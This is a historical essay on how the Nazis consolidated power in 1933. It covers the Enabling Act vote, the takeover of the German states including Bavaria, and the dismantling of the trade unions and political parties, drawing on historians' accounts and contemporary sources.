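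Protective custody was quicker than a prosecution and much harder to predict. The police released people and arrested them again without clear reason, and often made them report daily after their release. Custody worked as a deterrent partly because nobody could tell what would lead to arrest. Later in 1933 the Reich justice ministry tried to tie custody to some legal procedure, but by then the police were using it in place of trials and sentences, and the ministry achieved little.

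The worst episode of the summer was in Köpenick, a district of Berlin. In late June a Social Democrat, Anton Schmaus, shot three SA men in self-defence. In revenge, SA units abducted up to 500 people, tortured many of them and killed at least 23. The killings frightened the wider public and damaged the Nazi Party's image, which put pressure on its leaders to control the SA.

### What the Enabling Act changed

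Hitler wanted more than emergency powers, because those belonged to the president. In November 1932 he had told Hindenburg that he expected the Reichstag to pass an enabling act for a government led by him, according to an official statement printed in Schneider (1953). At the cabinet's first meeting, on 30 January 1933, Hugenberg proposed suppressing the Communist Party and then passing such an act. Hitler feared that a ban would set off a general strike and preferred to hold elections first.

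The act has five articles, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*. Article 1 let the cabinet make laws, including budgets and laws on borrowing. Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, provided they did not abolish the Reichstag or Reichsrat or alter the president's powers. Under Article 3 the chancellor, rather than the president, signed and published them. Article 4 removed parliament's say over treaties. Article 5 set an expiry date of 1 April 1937 and contained the clause on a change of government that the DNVP later hoped to use.

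Earlier enabling acts had let cabinets issue decrees with the force of law. Bracher argued that the 1933 act went much further, because it set up a second legislature that could also rewrite the constitution. The cabinet no longer needed Hindenburg's signature for its laws, and the Reichstag's right to annul emergency decrees did not apply to them.

Some conservative ministers noticed that the president was losing his role. On 15 March Hugenberg asked whether Hindenburg would have a part in the new laws. Meissner, head of Hindenburg's office, replied that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it. A letter from the justice ministry the next day, printed by Morsey, shows that Papen and the justice minister, Gürtner, both thought the president had to be involved. The cabinet nevertheless approved a draft that gave him no role on 20 March, and Papen was among the deputies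 who signed the bill.

The Enabling Act's expiry date had no practical effect, because a wholly Nazi Reichstag extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

### The arithmetic of 23 March

A constitutional amendment required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to attend and two thirds of those present to vote in favour. On 15 March Frick told the cabinet that 432 of 647 deputies had to attend if the Communist seats counted, and 378 of 566 if they did not. He advised against formally cancelling the seats. Göring suggested that the government could, if necessary, get its majority by having some Social Democrats removed from the chamber.

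The attendance test meant opponents could block the bill by staying away. The Nazis and the DNVP therefore proposed a change to the Reichstag's rules of procedure. Göring, the Reichstag's president, would be able to exclude deputies for up to sixty sitting days if they missed a sitting without leave, and deputies he could exclude in this way would count as present. The Social Democrats objected that this amounted to changing the constitution through the rules of procedure. The Centre Party's spokesman in the committee saw no reason to oppose the change, and the Reichstag adopted it at the start of the sitting on 23 March, before Hitler spoke.

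Minutes later the majority rejected a Social Democratic motion to free ten of the party's detained deputies. All 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* describes all of them as detained, but Morsey notes that some of the Social Democrats had already gone abroad. SA and SS men stood in the chamber while the deputies voted. The final result was 444 in favour and 94 against, and all 94 votes against came from Social Democrats.

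The 538 deputies present were enough to meet the attendance requirement even with the Communist seats counted, so the government did not need its new rule. The table shows what would have happened if some deputies had acted differently and the rest had voted as they did. It assumes that missing Communists and Social Democrats would have voted no, and that the two other absentees would have voted with their parties. The Centre had 73 deputies, of whom 72 took part, and its sister party, the Bavarian People's Party (BVP), had 19.

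| Scenario | Present | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 538 | 444 | 359 | Passes by 85 |
| Every deputy attends | 647 | 446 | 432 | Passes by 14 |
| Centre votes no | 538 | 372 | 359 | Passes by 13 |
| Centre votes no, all Social Democrats attend | 564 | 372 | 376 | Fails by 4 |
| Centre and BVP vote no | 538 | 353 | 359 | Fails by 6 |
| Centre votes no, every deputy attends | 647 | 373 | 432 | Fails by 59 |
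| Centre walks out | 466 | 372 | 311 | Passes |
| Centre and Social Democrats walk out | 372 | 372 | 248 | Fails on attendance under the old rules, passes under the new one |

The act would therefore have passed even with every elected deputy present, as long as the Centre and the smaller parties still supported it. But in a full Reichstag, the Centre could have defeated the bill on its own. The arrests made the government much less dependent on the Centre, whose deputies voted yes out of a mixture of fear and trust in Hitler's promises.

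Karl Bachem, a Centre Party veteran in Cologne, wrote two days later that the act would have passed even if the Centre had voted against it. Given the attendance that day, he was right, but the margin would have been only 13 votes. The bill would have failed if the BVP had also voted against it, or if the 26 missing Social Democrats had been there to do so. A joint walkout by the Centre and the Social Democrats would have left 372 deputies, too few for a quorum on either of Frick's counts, but under the new rule a walkout could no longer block the bill.

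A defeat in the Reichstag might not have stopped Hitler. On 22 March he told Ludwig Kaas, the priest who led the Centre Party, that without the act he would declare a state of emergency and carry out his measures anyway. But he would then have needed Hindenburg's signature for each decree.

### Why the courts did not intervene

A court could have found grounds to challenge the act. Gotthard Jasper, another historian whom Morsey reprints, concludes that parliament did not pass it lawfully. The arrests had left the Reichstag incomplete, and Hitler and the SA had threatened the deputies. The Reichsrat, which approved the bill the same evening, was not properly composed because the Reich had taken over the state governments.

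Repgen takes a different view of the arrests, arguing that deputies had no immunity from the time Hindenburg dissolved the old Reichstag until the one elected on 5 March met on 21 March. During that period, the police could detain Communist deputies under the Fire Decree like anyone else. The content of the Enabling Act was also hard to challenge, since most lawyers accepted that parliament could change any part of the constitution if it followed the procedure. Jasper agrees that parliament could even create a dictatorship this way.

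The Supreme Court accepted the vote and ignored the deputies' absence. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, most judges believed the process had been legitimate and felt that, as servants of the state, they owed its government their loyalty. The museum quotes Erich Schultze, who held that the "Nazi Revolution" meant Hitler's new ideas, not the overthrow of the existing order. But Schultze was one of the first Supreme Court judges to join the Nazi Party, so his opinion is poor evidence of what the others thought. They may have stayed silent because they believed the process was legitimate, or because they were cautious.

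Judges also had practical reasons to be cautious. The most urgent cases, those of people in protective custody, no longer came before them. In his speech on 23 March, Hitler promised that judges would keep their tenure, but in the same sentence called for "elasticity" in their verdicts for the sake of preserving society. A court that struck down the act would have had to rely on the police to enforce its ruling.

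### Fraenkel's dual state

German courts went on working after March 1933, so the country was not simply lawless. In *The Dual State* (New York, 1941), the jurist Ernst Fraenkel tried to explain how law and terror could coexist. He distinguished a "normative state", in which officials and courts applied statutes, from a "prerogative state", in which the authorities acted by arbitrary measures and violence.

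In Fraenkel's account, the normative state and the prerogative state had no fixed border between them. Civil courts still enforced contracts and settled property disputes, so businesses could plan ahead. But the political authorities could declare any matter political, which removed it from the courts' jurisdiction. People kept their legal rights only as long as the police chose not to intervene. When the justice ministry tried and failed to regulate protective custody, officials of the normative state lost a dispute over where the border lay.

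Fraenkel called the Fire Decree the "constitutional charter" of the Third Reich because it let the police act outside ordinary law. Raithel and Strenge think this phrase plays down the Enabling Act, which was just as fundamental. In Fraenkel's terms, the decree freed the prerogative state from the courts, while the act let the cabinet rewrite the statutes that the normative state applied.

### Legality and force

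Some historians think the Enabling Act mattered little. Georg May argued in 1983 that it gave Hitler no power he did not already have, though May had a reason to play the act down because he was defending the Centre Party against what he saw as unfair blame. Stibbe (2024), in *Ein Tag im März*, writes that most historians of the Third Reich see the Reichstag fire and the Fire Decree as a more important turning point than the act's passage on 23 March. Hitler told the Reichstag that he was asking it to grant what he could have taken anyway.

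Force clearly came before legal authority in some places, as with Göring's shooting order, and the SA tortured people in cellars without waiting for it. A different legal text is unlikely to have saved the Communist Party.

Hitler nevertheless spent three weeks securing a vote that he said he did not need. He told the cabinet that the Centre's support would raise the government's prestige abroad, and he told the Reichstag that acting lawfully would make it easier to win over people who still stood apart from the Nazis. Goebbels wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich under the constitution as well. According to the historian Joachim Fest, the act also freed Hitler from dependence on the president's decree powers and on his conservative partners.

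Legality mattered most for the people whose work the government needed. Stormtroopers could beat up a Communist, but the government also needed policemen, clerks and warders to arrest 8,000 party officials in the Rhineland and the Ruhr and to hold people in police cells and court prisons. Most of these staff had served the republic. The local forces that the authorities in Hildesheim had to correct on 7 March had still expected judges to be involved. Once their superiors told them that the law excluded judges, they had an official reason to stop asking for a judge's involvement. It is not known how many would have refused without the decree.

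In 1933 the police still needed the legal cover of a decree signed by the president, but this need faded as the regime grew stronger. By 1940 the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the political police, was deriving unlimited powers from its "overall mandate" in building the National Socialist state, and it cited the Fire Decree less and less.

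## How the federal states were taken over in March 1933

The Reich had no police force of its own. The states employed the police and ran most of the administration, as the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, an online encyclopedia of Bavarian history, points out. To have opponents arrested in Munich or Stuttgart, a chancellor therefore depended on state ministers he had not chosen. At the start of March 1933 Hitler's party controlled the police in Prussia and a few small states, and by 10 March it controlled the police in every state.

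Hitler did not have to seize Prussia, because Papen had already done so in July 1932.

### The removal of Prussia's government in July 1932

Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led Prussia for most of the time since 1920. In the state election of 24 April 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together won 219 of the 423 seats. The two parties would not work together, and nobody could form a majority without one of them. Braun's cabinet resigned but stayed on as a caretaker government until the state parliament could elect a successor.

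Papen, then chancellor, wanted an authoritarian government that depended on the president rather than on parliament. On 14 July Hindenburg signed an undated decree against Prussia and left Papen to decide when to use it. Three days later people died in clashes between the SA and Communists in Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg. Papen's government had lifted a ban on the SA the month before, but he now argued that Prussia could no longer keep order.

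The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 20 July 1932) made the chancellor Reich commissioner for Prussia. He could dismiss its ministers, take over the minister-president's duties and appoint others to run the ministries. A second decree placed the police in Berlin and Brandenburg under the defence minister.

Carl Severing, Prussia's interior minister, told Papen that he would yield only to force. Severing commanded 90,000 policemen, against an army of 100,000. That afternoon he let Papen's new police chief and two officers lead him out of his ministry. Otto Klepper, the finance minister, wrote a year later that Papen had seemed very unsure. According to Klepper, he had suggested an hour's break to discuss what to do, but Severing stayed in his seat, and Papen's side called in the army only after that. Klepper was writing in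 exile and with hindsight, but the Social Democrats' executive had indeed decided on 16 July not to resist, because it feared a civil war. A general strike looked hopeless with so many people out of work, and Prussia could still go to court.

Bavaria and Baden joined Prussia's lawsuit because they feared the same treatment. On 25 October the State Court, which decided constitutional disputes, ruled that Prussia had not neglected its duties, so the president could not punish it. But he could act to restore order, and for that purpose a commissioner could temporarily take over the ministers' powers. The commissioner could not remove the ministers permanently or speak for Prussia in the Reichsrat. The Spectator (1932) described the ruling as damaging to the government's prestige. Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* calls it in effect a validation of the takeover, since the commissioners carried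 on as before. This second reading fits what followed, as Braun's ministers went on holding weekly meetings while Papen's commissioners ran the police and replaced senior officials. The ruling also meant that a state that had broken no law could lose control of its police if the Reich found that order was in danger.

On 6 February 1933 Hindenburg signed a decree that took away the powers the court had left to Braun's ministers. They sued again but dropped the case in March, according to the American ambassador (Sackett, 1933, *The Ambassador in Germany (Sackett) to the Secretary of State*). A victory in court would have come too late. Sackett had reported in mid-February that Nazis had replaced practically all the police commissioners in Prussia.

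### The pattern of 5 to 10 March

In the states that the Nazis did not yet run, the takeovers followed much the same steps. After the election of 5 March, SA and SS men gathered outside a town hall or ministry and demanded that the swastika flag fly over it. Party leaders then claimed that public order had broken down. Frick, the Reich interior minister, invoked the decree of 28 February by telegram and transferred the police to a Reich commissioner. The state government either resigned or found that nobody obeyed it.

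A state government had no good response to the SA, since using police force increased the disorder and holding back made the government seem unable to keep order. Frick alone judged whether a state had failed to keep order, and the Prussian case had shown that a court might need three months to review such a decision.

The smaller states gave way within a day or two. In Bremen, according to the Evening Star's *The German States* (1933), stormtroopers demanded that the Senate, the city's government, resign. The Senate hoisted the Nazi flag over the town hall and eventually resigned. Lübeck's Senate resigned as well, and Nazi flags went up in Mannheim, Karlsruhe, Kiel and other towns. Baden's government sent Hitler a protest and got no answer. Officials in Berlin said they would examine the states' complaints but that these could no longer change anything. By 10 March, the Press Association's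 *Nazis Stern Rule* listed Baden, Württemberg, Saxony and Bavaria among the states the Nazis had taken.

Events in Baden show how important control of the police was. Lothar Barck, the head of the interior ministry's police department, had lost his post under Nazi pressure before the election. Later in March, a Social Democratic deputy in Freiburg shot two policemen who were trying to enter his home and arrest him. Sackett reported that the Reich commissioner responded by ordering the arrest of every Communist and Social Democrat who represented Baden in the Reichstag or the state parliament. More than 100 deputies and party officials were soon in custody.

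### Munich on 9 March

Hitler expected the strongest resistance in Bavaria, from Catholics and monarchists. Bavaria's minister-president since 1924, Heinrich Held of the Bavarian People's Party (BVP), had tried to prepare. Hindenburg assured the Bavarian government that he did not plan to send a commissioner. The state cracked down on the Communists so that Berlin would have no pretext to intervene, and the BVP revived its self-defence force, the Bayernwacht, which was weak compared with the SA.

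In February some monarchists and BVP politicians proposed making Crown Prince Rupprecht head of state in Bavaria, reasoning that the Reich government could hardly remove a king. Minister-President Held set conditions so strict that they amounted to a refusal. On 1 March Hitler warned Held that restoring the monarchy would lead to catastrophe.

Four days later the Nazis won 43.1 per cent of the vote in Bavaria and the BVP 27.2 per cent. On 7 March Held's cabinet agreed to negotiate a coalition with the Nazis, which Held had previously refused to consider. Hitler supported the talks, but in Berlin he was also planning the next steps in Bavaria with Ernst Röhm, the leader of the SA, and Adolf Wagner, the Nazi Party's regional leader in Munich.

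At midday on 9 March, while the SA massed in the city, Röhm, Wagner and the SS leader Heinrich Himmler came to Held's office. They said that order was in danger and demanded that he appoint Franz von Epp, a retired general and Nazi deputy, as general state commissioner. Held immediately called a cabinet meeting. The ministers refused the demand and again offered a coalition. They appealed to Hindenburg for support and asked the army in Munich to intervene, but neither helped.

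In the afternoon the Nazi leaders returned, this time with Epp, and were refused. The refusal no longer mattered, because Frick had already ordered Epp's appointment as Reich commissioner. Nazi headquarters in Munich knew of the order that afternoon, but Frick did not telegraph the Bavarian government until 8.45 pm. Held protested against the order.

The Bavarian police tried for a long time to stop stormtroopers from raising the swastika over the parliament building, the Press Association reported, but by midnight the Nazis controlled the city. Epp addressed a torchlit victory rally on the Odeonsplatz, beside which Bavarian police had fired on Hitler and his followers during their 1923 putsch. He told the crowd that the Nazis had come to maintain law and order. SA men occupied the ministries and assaulted both the interior minister, Karl Stützel, and Fritz Schäffer, who ran the finance ministry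 and led the BVP.

Frick supposedly acted without Hitler's or Hindenburg's knowledge, which is hard to believe in Hitler's case because he had just been planning the operation. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns treats it as an open question why Röhm asked Held to appoint a state commissioner when Berlin was about to impose a Reich commissioner. One possible reason is that if Held had appointed Epp himself, Bavaria would have had no federal intervention to challenge in court.

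### How Epp exceeded his powers

Held's cabinet met again on 10 March. Frick's order covered only public safety and order, so the ministers took it literally and tried to go on running everything else. *Hitler and Henchmen* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Post, wrongly reported that the cabinet had resigned for fear of a demonstration.

Epp ignored this limit. He appointed commissioners for every ministry, which he had no legal right to do, and Röhm's SA special commissioners moved into government and district offices. Hitler came to Munich on 12 and 13 March to negotiate over a regular majority government, but left without a decision. Ziegler, in *Cabinet Held IV, 1932-1933*, describes the takeover and the talks as overlapping. The talks gave the ministers some reason to wait for a legal settlement while the commissioners took over their offices.

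On 15 March Held was ill, had lost his official residence and had received threats. He wrote that he was resigning and leaving for Switzerland, then immediately retracted this and said he was going on sick leave. Epp deliberately ignored the correction. The next day Epp announced that he had taken over the whole government because Held had resigned. Held accepted this from Switzerland on 27 March. According to Ziegler, no other head of a state government held out as long.

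### The laws that made the change permanent

The commissioners held office under an emergency decree that was in principle temporary. On 22 March Hitler promised the Centre Party that he would leave the states alone, and the next day he promised the Reichstag that they would continue to exist. On 31 March his cabinet used the Enabling Act to start reorganizing the states.

The *Preliminary Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire*, of 31 March, gave the Nazis and their allies control of the state parliaments without new state elections. In Bavaria, where the Nazis had previously held 43 of 128 seats, they and the DNVP now had 56, against 30 for the BVP and 17 for the Social Democrats. The text in Reichsgesetzblatt (1933) set a four-year term for the new parliaments and ruled out early dissolution, except that dissolving the Reichstag would dissolve them too. The law also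 cancelled the seats that the Communists had won in the Reichstag and the Prussian parliament. At the end of April, Bavaria's parliament passed an enabling act against the votes of the Social Democrats and never met again.

The *Second Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire*, of 7 April, replaced the temporary commissioners with permanent Reich governors. A governor could appoint and dismiss the head of a state government, and state parliaments could no longer vote ministers out. The president could remove a governor at any time at the chancellor's request. In Bavaria, Epp became governor and on 12 April named Ludwig Siebert, the mayor of Lindau, minister-president. Bavaria now had a regular government again, formed without a vote in its parliament.

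These two laws left the states in existence, with governments that took their policy from Berlin. The *Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 30 January 1934) abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereign powers to the Reich, made their governments subordinate to Hitler's and put the governors under Frick's supervision. Göring took the bill through three readings in under five minutes, without debate. A Swiss diplomat who was in the chamber wrote in a report, published by Dodis, the Swiss collection of diplomatic documents, that it was hardly possible to survey the law's consequences.

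The Reichsrat unanimously approved this law, and two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat. Reichsgesetzblatt's *Law About the Abolishment of the Senate* (1934), of 14 February, transferred its remaining functions to Reich ministers. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Reich Supreme* (1934) reported the government's explanation that the house had become superfluous, which was accurate because its members had represented governments that now took orders from Berlin. The abolition law also closed the states' missions in Berlin, including the Bavarian legation, whose head had repeatedly tried to mediate in March 1933.

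### Why caretaker governments were easy to remove

Held, like Braun, led a caretaker government. His coalition had lost its majority in 1930 and resigned. Under the Bavarian constitution, parliament needed an absolute majority to elect a new minister-president or to dissolve itself, and the parties could not agree on either. Ziegler lists six other states in the same position by the end of 1932: Lübeck, Saxony, Hamburg, Württemberg, Prussia and Hesse.

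Ziegler doubts that such a government was weak. Held's cabinet had already resigned, so parliament could not overthrow it, and it always found a majority for its budget. However, it could not appoint new ministers without parliament, so senior officials ran two of the five ministries. Its main problem was public legitimacy. The Reich government had no majority either until the March 1933 election gave Hitler's coalition one. Hitler could then claim a popular mandate that Held lacked, and no majority in the Bavarian parliament would publicly defend the old cabinet.

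But the lack of a majority can't be the main reason these governments fell. Baden and Bremen, which are not on Ziegler's list, gave way in the same week, while Held's caretaker government lasted longest. Even a government with a solid majority would have needed someone to enforce its rights against Frick, and neither the president nor the army was willing to.

### Did Bavaria collapse or was it overwhelmed?

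Historians still disagree about whether Bavaria fell because it was weak and drifting towards fascism or because Berlin overpowered it. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns links the dispute to Falk Wiesemann's 1975 study and Karl Schwend's 1954 study.

There is good evidence that the Nazis' opponents in Bavaria were weak. The BVP and the Social Democrats together had a bare majority after the 1932 election, with 65 of the 128 seats, but they disliked each other too much to seriously consider a coalition. The monarchists were divided. After 5 March the cabinet was ready to share power with the Nazis, and on 9 March Minister-President Held did not let the police fire on the SA.

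But the timing on 9 March favours the second view. The Bavarian cabinet refused the Nazis' demand, and Frick appointed Epp before the Nazi leaders had heard its answer. A more united Bavaria could have refused more firmly, but Frick would still have sent the telegram appointing Epp.

The comparison with 1923 is also less damaging to Held than it looks, because the police were then defending the state against rebels with the Reich government on their side. In 1933 the Reich interior minister supported the SA's demands and could cite a decree signed by Hindenburg. If the police had opened fire, Held would have risked a fight with the army, and Göring already commanded the Prussian police. Bavaria's best chance of resisting alongside Prussia had probably passed in July 1932, when Severing still had 90,000 policemen and Bavaria responded by joining a lawsuit.

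## How the trade unions and political parties were ended

By late March 1933 Hitler's party controlled the police in every state, and his cabinet could make laws without parliament. The trade unions could still try to stop the railways, power stations and factories with a general strike, but they never called one. A general strike had helped defeat a military putsch in 1920, and Hitler did not ban the Communist Party on his first day in office because he feared another strike.

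### The strength of the free unions

The "free" unions were the ones allied with the Social Democrats. Those for manual workers belonged to the General German Trade Union Federation (ADGB), led by Theodor Leipart, and those for white-collar workers belonged to a sister federation. There were also smaller Christian and liberal unions. The Communists had set up a rival organisation, and the Nazis had the National Socialist Factory Cell Organisation (NSBO).

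The ADGB, the free trade union federation, still had 13,129 local branches in October 1932, according to Schönhoven in *Strategie des Nichtstuns?*. But the unions had fewer than half as many members as in 1920, according to *When the Nazis raided the union headquarters* (2023), published by IG Metall, the present-day metalworkers' union. Employment figures mattered most for a strike. At the end of January 1933, 46.7 per cent of free union members were unemployed and another 23.3 per cent were on short time, leaving only 30 per cent in full-time work, according to the historian Helga Grebing in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Winkler, Klönne and colleagues 1983). Unemployed members could join a demonstration but could not shut down a factory, and employers could easily replace workers who walked out.

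### Why the unions did not call a general strike

On 31 January Leipart told the ADGB's federal committee that the watchword was "organisation, not demonstration". The historian Michael Schneider describes this policy in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *In die Illegalität gedrängt. Zur Flucht gezwungen. Ermordet* (2020). Most of the union federations jointly warned their members against hasty local action because they feared giving the government a pretext for a coup. They also appealed for discipline when the Communists called for a general strike. On 13 February Leipart's deputy, Peter Grassmann, said a general strike was a terrible weapon, to be used only when the life or death of the working class was at stake. Looking back, Schneider thinks this was exactly the situation at the time.

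Union and Social Democratic leaders considered a strike when Hitler took office. According to the Bundestag's *Die Zerschlagung der freien Gewerkschaften am 2. Mai 1933* (2008), they rejected it because of legal doubts, their own weakness and the likely bloodshed among their followers. The SA had about half a million men, and the unions could not expect the army to help them. Many officials also expected Hitler's government to collapse as quickly as the previous ones. At worst, they expected repression like that under Bismarck's law against the socialists, which the movement had outlived in the nineteenth century.

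A joint strike with the Communists was hardly possible. Schönhoven describes the typical Social Democrat as a skilled worker in his forties and the typical Communist recruit as an unemployed man in his twenties who often left the party within months. The Social Democrats were defending the republic, while the Communists wanted to overthrow it and called the Social Democrats "social fascists". Communist membership rose from 133,000 in January 1930 to 330,000 in November 1932, but Communists led just over 250 of the ADGB's local branches, so the party that most wanted a strike had little influence over the people who still had jobs.

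Grebing adds that the leaders and the members were waiting for each other. In November 1932 the Social Democratic chairman, Otto Wels, told party officials that revolutions are not made but come, while local activists thought that only the national leaders could take responsibility for a decisive fight. Workers in one city, Lübeck, did strike, for one hour on 3 February, after Nazi thugs attacked and injured the Social Democratic politician Julius Leber and the authorities arrested him. Leber had built up an unusually strong party in Lübeck, so the strike is weak evidence that workers elsewhere would have done the same.

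Woytinsky, an economist who worked for the ADGB, recalls in his memoir *Stormy Passage* that he asked Leipart about a general strike that spring. Leipart answered that the unions should have struck on 28 February, the day after the Reichstag fire. At the time, however, the unions had put their hopes in the election of 5 March.

### The unions' attempts to come to terms with Hitler

The election gave Hitler's coalition a majority, and the unions began to prepare for a longer period of Nazi government. Violence against them was increasing. On 13 March alone, the ADGB's executive received reports of attacks from more than 20 places. That month the federation told President Hindenburg that the Nazis had permanently occupied 25 union buildings. Attackers murdered several union officials. In Hanover, Frankfurt and Stuttgart a few officials prepared to defend the unions with weapons, but the national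 leadership only complained and offered to work with the government if it restrained its followers.

The ADGB's offers went further each time. On 21 March it accepted that the state could intervene in disputes between workers and employers, and declared that protecting workers' interests mattered more than the form of their organisation. On 9 April it offered to put itself at the service of the new state and proposed that a Reich commissioner supervise the unions. Frick had used commissioners to take over the German states a month earlier. On 13 April Leipart and two colleagues discussed the unions' future with representatives of the NSBO, who demanded that he hand over his post to a Nazi, which he refused to do.

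The government had meanwhile declared 1 May a paid public holiday, which the labour movement had long wanted and the republic had never made permanent. It invited the unions to march under their own banners. In Woytinsky's account, Leipart read the invitation to his board in a trembling voice and said they had no choice. Woytinsky replied that they could hand over the unions or let the Nazis take them, and advised them "Not to surrender". His memoir is not a neutral record, since it shows him giving the advice that later looked right.

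The unions nevertheless told their members to take part. About a million people gathered at Tempelhof in Berlin by IG Metall's count, and 1.5 million by the Bundestag's. It is hard to tell how many of them supported Hitler, because many union members marched reluctantly. The next day, the Nazi press agency claimed that the entire working class had declared itself for the government, and used this to justify what the Nazis did next.

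### Ley's plan for 2 May

The Nazis had been planning to eliminate the unions since early April, according to German History in Documents and Images, so the talks of 13 April took place after preparations had begun. Robert Ley, who ran the Nazi Party's political organisation, set out the plan on 21 April in *Circular by Robert Ley* (Ley, 1933), a party order that cited no law. The circular made the Gauleiters, the party's regional leaders, responsible for carrying out the operation with men from the NSBO. The SA and SS were to occupy the buildings and make the arrests. The operation would start everywhere at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 May.

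The circular listed the places to occupy: union headquarters and offices, the district and local committees of both free federations, and the branches and pay offices of the workers' bank. It included Social Democratic party buildings only where unions had offices in them. The table shows its instructions on people and money.

| Person or asset | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Union chairmen, district secretaries, bank branch directors | Take into protective custody |
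| Chairmen of local committees, union employees | Urge to continue working |
| Treasurers allowed to stay | Place under a Nazi commissioner, who countersigns receipts |
| Funds and accounts | Block until 6 p.m. on Thursday 4 May |
| Benefits and other regular payments | Guarantee once the block ends |

The arrests would remove the people who could organise a strike across a whole trade or district. Local officials and clerks were less dangerous, and they were harder to replace because they knew the members and could keep the offices running. Exceptions to these rules needed a Gauleiter's permission. Blocking the accounts would stop union officials from moving money before the commissioners took control of it.

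Ley did not want to give ordinary members a reason to protest. He wrote that they should see the operation as directed against an outdated system, not against them. Benefits had to continue to avoid causing "a feeling of uneasiness", an obvious danger when nearly half the members were out of work. Party speakers were to hold mass meetings as soon as possible and assure workers that their rights were safe.

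### The occupation and the German Labour Front

The SA, the SS and the NSBO met no significant resistance on 2 May. Ley had demanded strict discipline, but Hans Schwert, a trade unionist who watched the attack in Frankfurt, remembered Nazis arriving by the busload, kicking in the doors and beating union staff out onto the street. IG Metall writes that the Nazis arrested and mistreated thousands of people that day and murdered some on the spot.

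At about 2 p.m., Ley told Hitler that everything had gone smoothly. Hitler stressed that workers should not suffer financially, and Ley's committee promised that payments would resume in full the next day, earlier than the circular had planned. The press statement of 2 May, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *News agency reports on the Nazi takeover of the trade unions* (1933), said that the Nazis opposed only the old leaders and would not touch workers' rights, but threatened saboteurs with severe punishment. The NSBO's newspaper became the ADGB's official organ, with a planned circulation of about four million.

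On 4 May the remaining unions submitted to commissioners from the NSBO. On 10 May Ley founded the German Labour Front, which included employers as well as workers. It absorbed the Christian and liberal unions by the end of June and had more than 25 million members at its height. The confiscated union funds helped pay for its cheap holidays and leisure activities, which made the regime more popular among workers.

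The Labour Front did not negotiate wages, so it was not a union. German History in Documents and Images' *Aufruf der Deutschen Arbeitsfront nach Auflösung der freien Gewerkschaften* (1933) notes that wages and contracts were regulated elsewhere. A law of 19 May gave this task to labour trustees, state officials whose decisions bound workers and employers. Workers kept their benefits for the time being but lost the right to bargain over pay.

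### The end of the parties

The Enabling Act had left the parties with little power. The Zachor Foundation's *Germany proclaimed a one-party state* records that on 10 May the authorities confiscated the Social Democrats' property, including their buildings and newspapers. A week later the Reichstag met for the last time with the old parties present, though Bundestag (2024) notes that the Communists and some of the Social Democrats were missing. The Social Democrats who attended voted for Hitler's foreign policy resolution, but on 22 June Frick still banned the party from all political activity.

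The other parties dissolved themselves between 27 June and 5 July, starting with Hugenberg's DNVP. Heinrich Brüning, the former chancellor, had become leader of the Centre Party in May and tried to save it by working with the Nazis. According to the Bundestag's *Das Ende der Parteien*, the Vatican then undermined him by accepting a ban on party politics for Catholic clergy in its treaty with the German government. A priest had led the Centre until that spring, and the ban deprived the party of much of its support. On 28 June Goebbels told Brüning to dissolve the party as quickly as possible. The Bavarian People's Party gave up on 4 July after mass arrests. The Centre was the last to dissolve, the next day, after more of its leading politicians were arrested. "Self-dissolution" is therefore a misleading term for the end of the two Catholic parties.

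The law of 14 July made the Nazi Party the only legal party and prohibited new ones. Rossol and Ziemann point out that the date was the anniversary of the storming of the Bastille. No other party was still operating legally, so the law mainly stopped people from forming parties again.

The Nazis treated the parties differently from the unions because the parties were less useful to them. A union paid benefits and had staff who knew its members, so it was worth taking over intact. Once the government could legislate without the Reichstag, it had no comparable use for a rival party's organisation.

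### Whether accommodation helped the unions

The free unions' offers did not save them, but the Nazis also hated these unions most. The treatment of the other unions shows whether a less hostile organisation could get better terms.

| Union | Attempt to adapt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist clerks' union (DHV) | Congratulated Hitler on 1 February | Coordinated itself within weeks |
| Liberal white-collar union (GDA) | Offered to cooperate after the March election | Lost its leader on 28 April |
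| Christian unions | Offered to help build the new state in mid-March | Submitted on 4 May, absorbed by end of June |
| Free unions | Offered their organisation to the state on 9 April | Occupied on 2 May |

None of these unions remained independent. Most historians say that the GDA, which had 301,244 members at the end of 1932, coordinated itself. *Die nationalsozialistische ›Gleichschaltung‹ des Gewerkschaftsbundes der Angestellten (GDA) im Jahr 1933* (Watermann, 2016) argues instead that its leaders tried to adapt to save the organisation under growing Nazi pressure. Its long-standing head, Gustav Schneider, had to go on leave and then resigned. His deputy, who had just gone over to the Nazis, replaced him but soon lost the post as well.

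The Christian unions survived for a few more weeks because Ley's circular mainly targeted the free unions and left any action against others to the Gauleiters. The free unions' leaders probably made the takeover easier by discouraging local resistance for weeks and telling members to march on 1 May, which left the members with no plan for the following morning.

### Whether resistance could have succeeded

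Grebing describes a long dispute among historians over whether the labour movement could have fought. Karl Dietrich Bracher and Erich Matthias saw Papen's takeover of Prussia in July 1932 as the last real chance. Karl Rohe doubted that resistance could have worked even then. He thought most members of the Iron Front, the defence alliance of Social Democrats and unions, would have followed a call to resist, but only a few activist groups were ready to fight regardless of the consequences.

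Grebing distinguishes between being willing to fight and being able to keep fighting. She cites a 1929–30 survey of workers and employees by the psychologist Erich Fromm, who judged that only 15 per cent of the left's supporters had the courage and readiness for sacrifice needed to lead others in a crisis. He considered another 25 per cent reliable but not ardent. Fromm based his judgement on questionnaires that people filled in before the worst of the depression, so it can't show how they would have acted in 1933.

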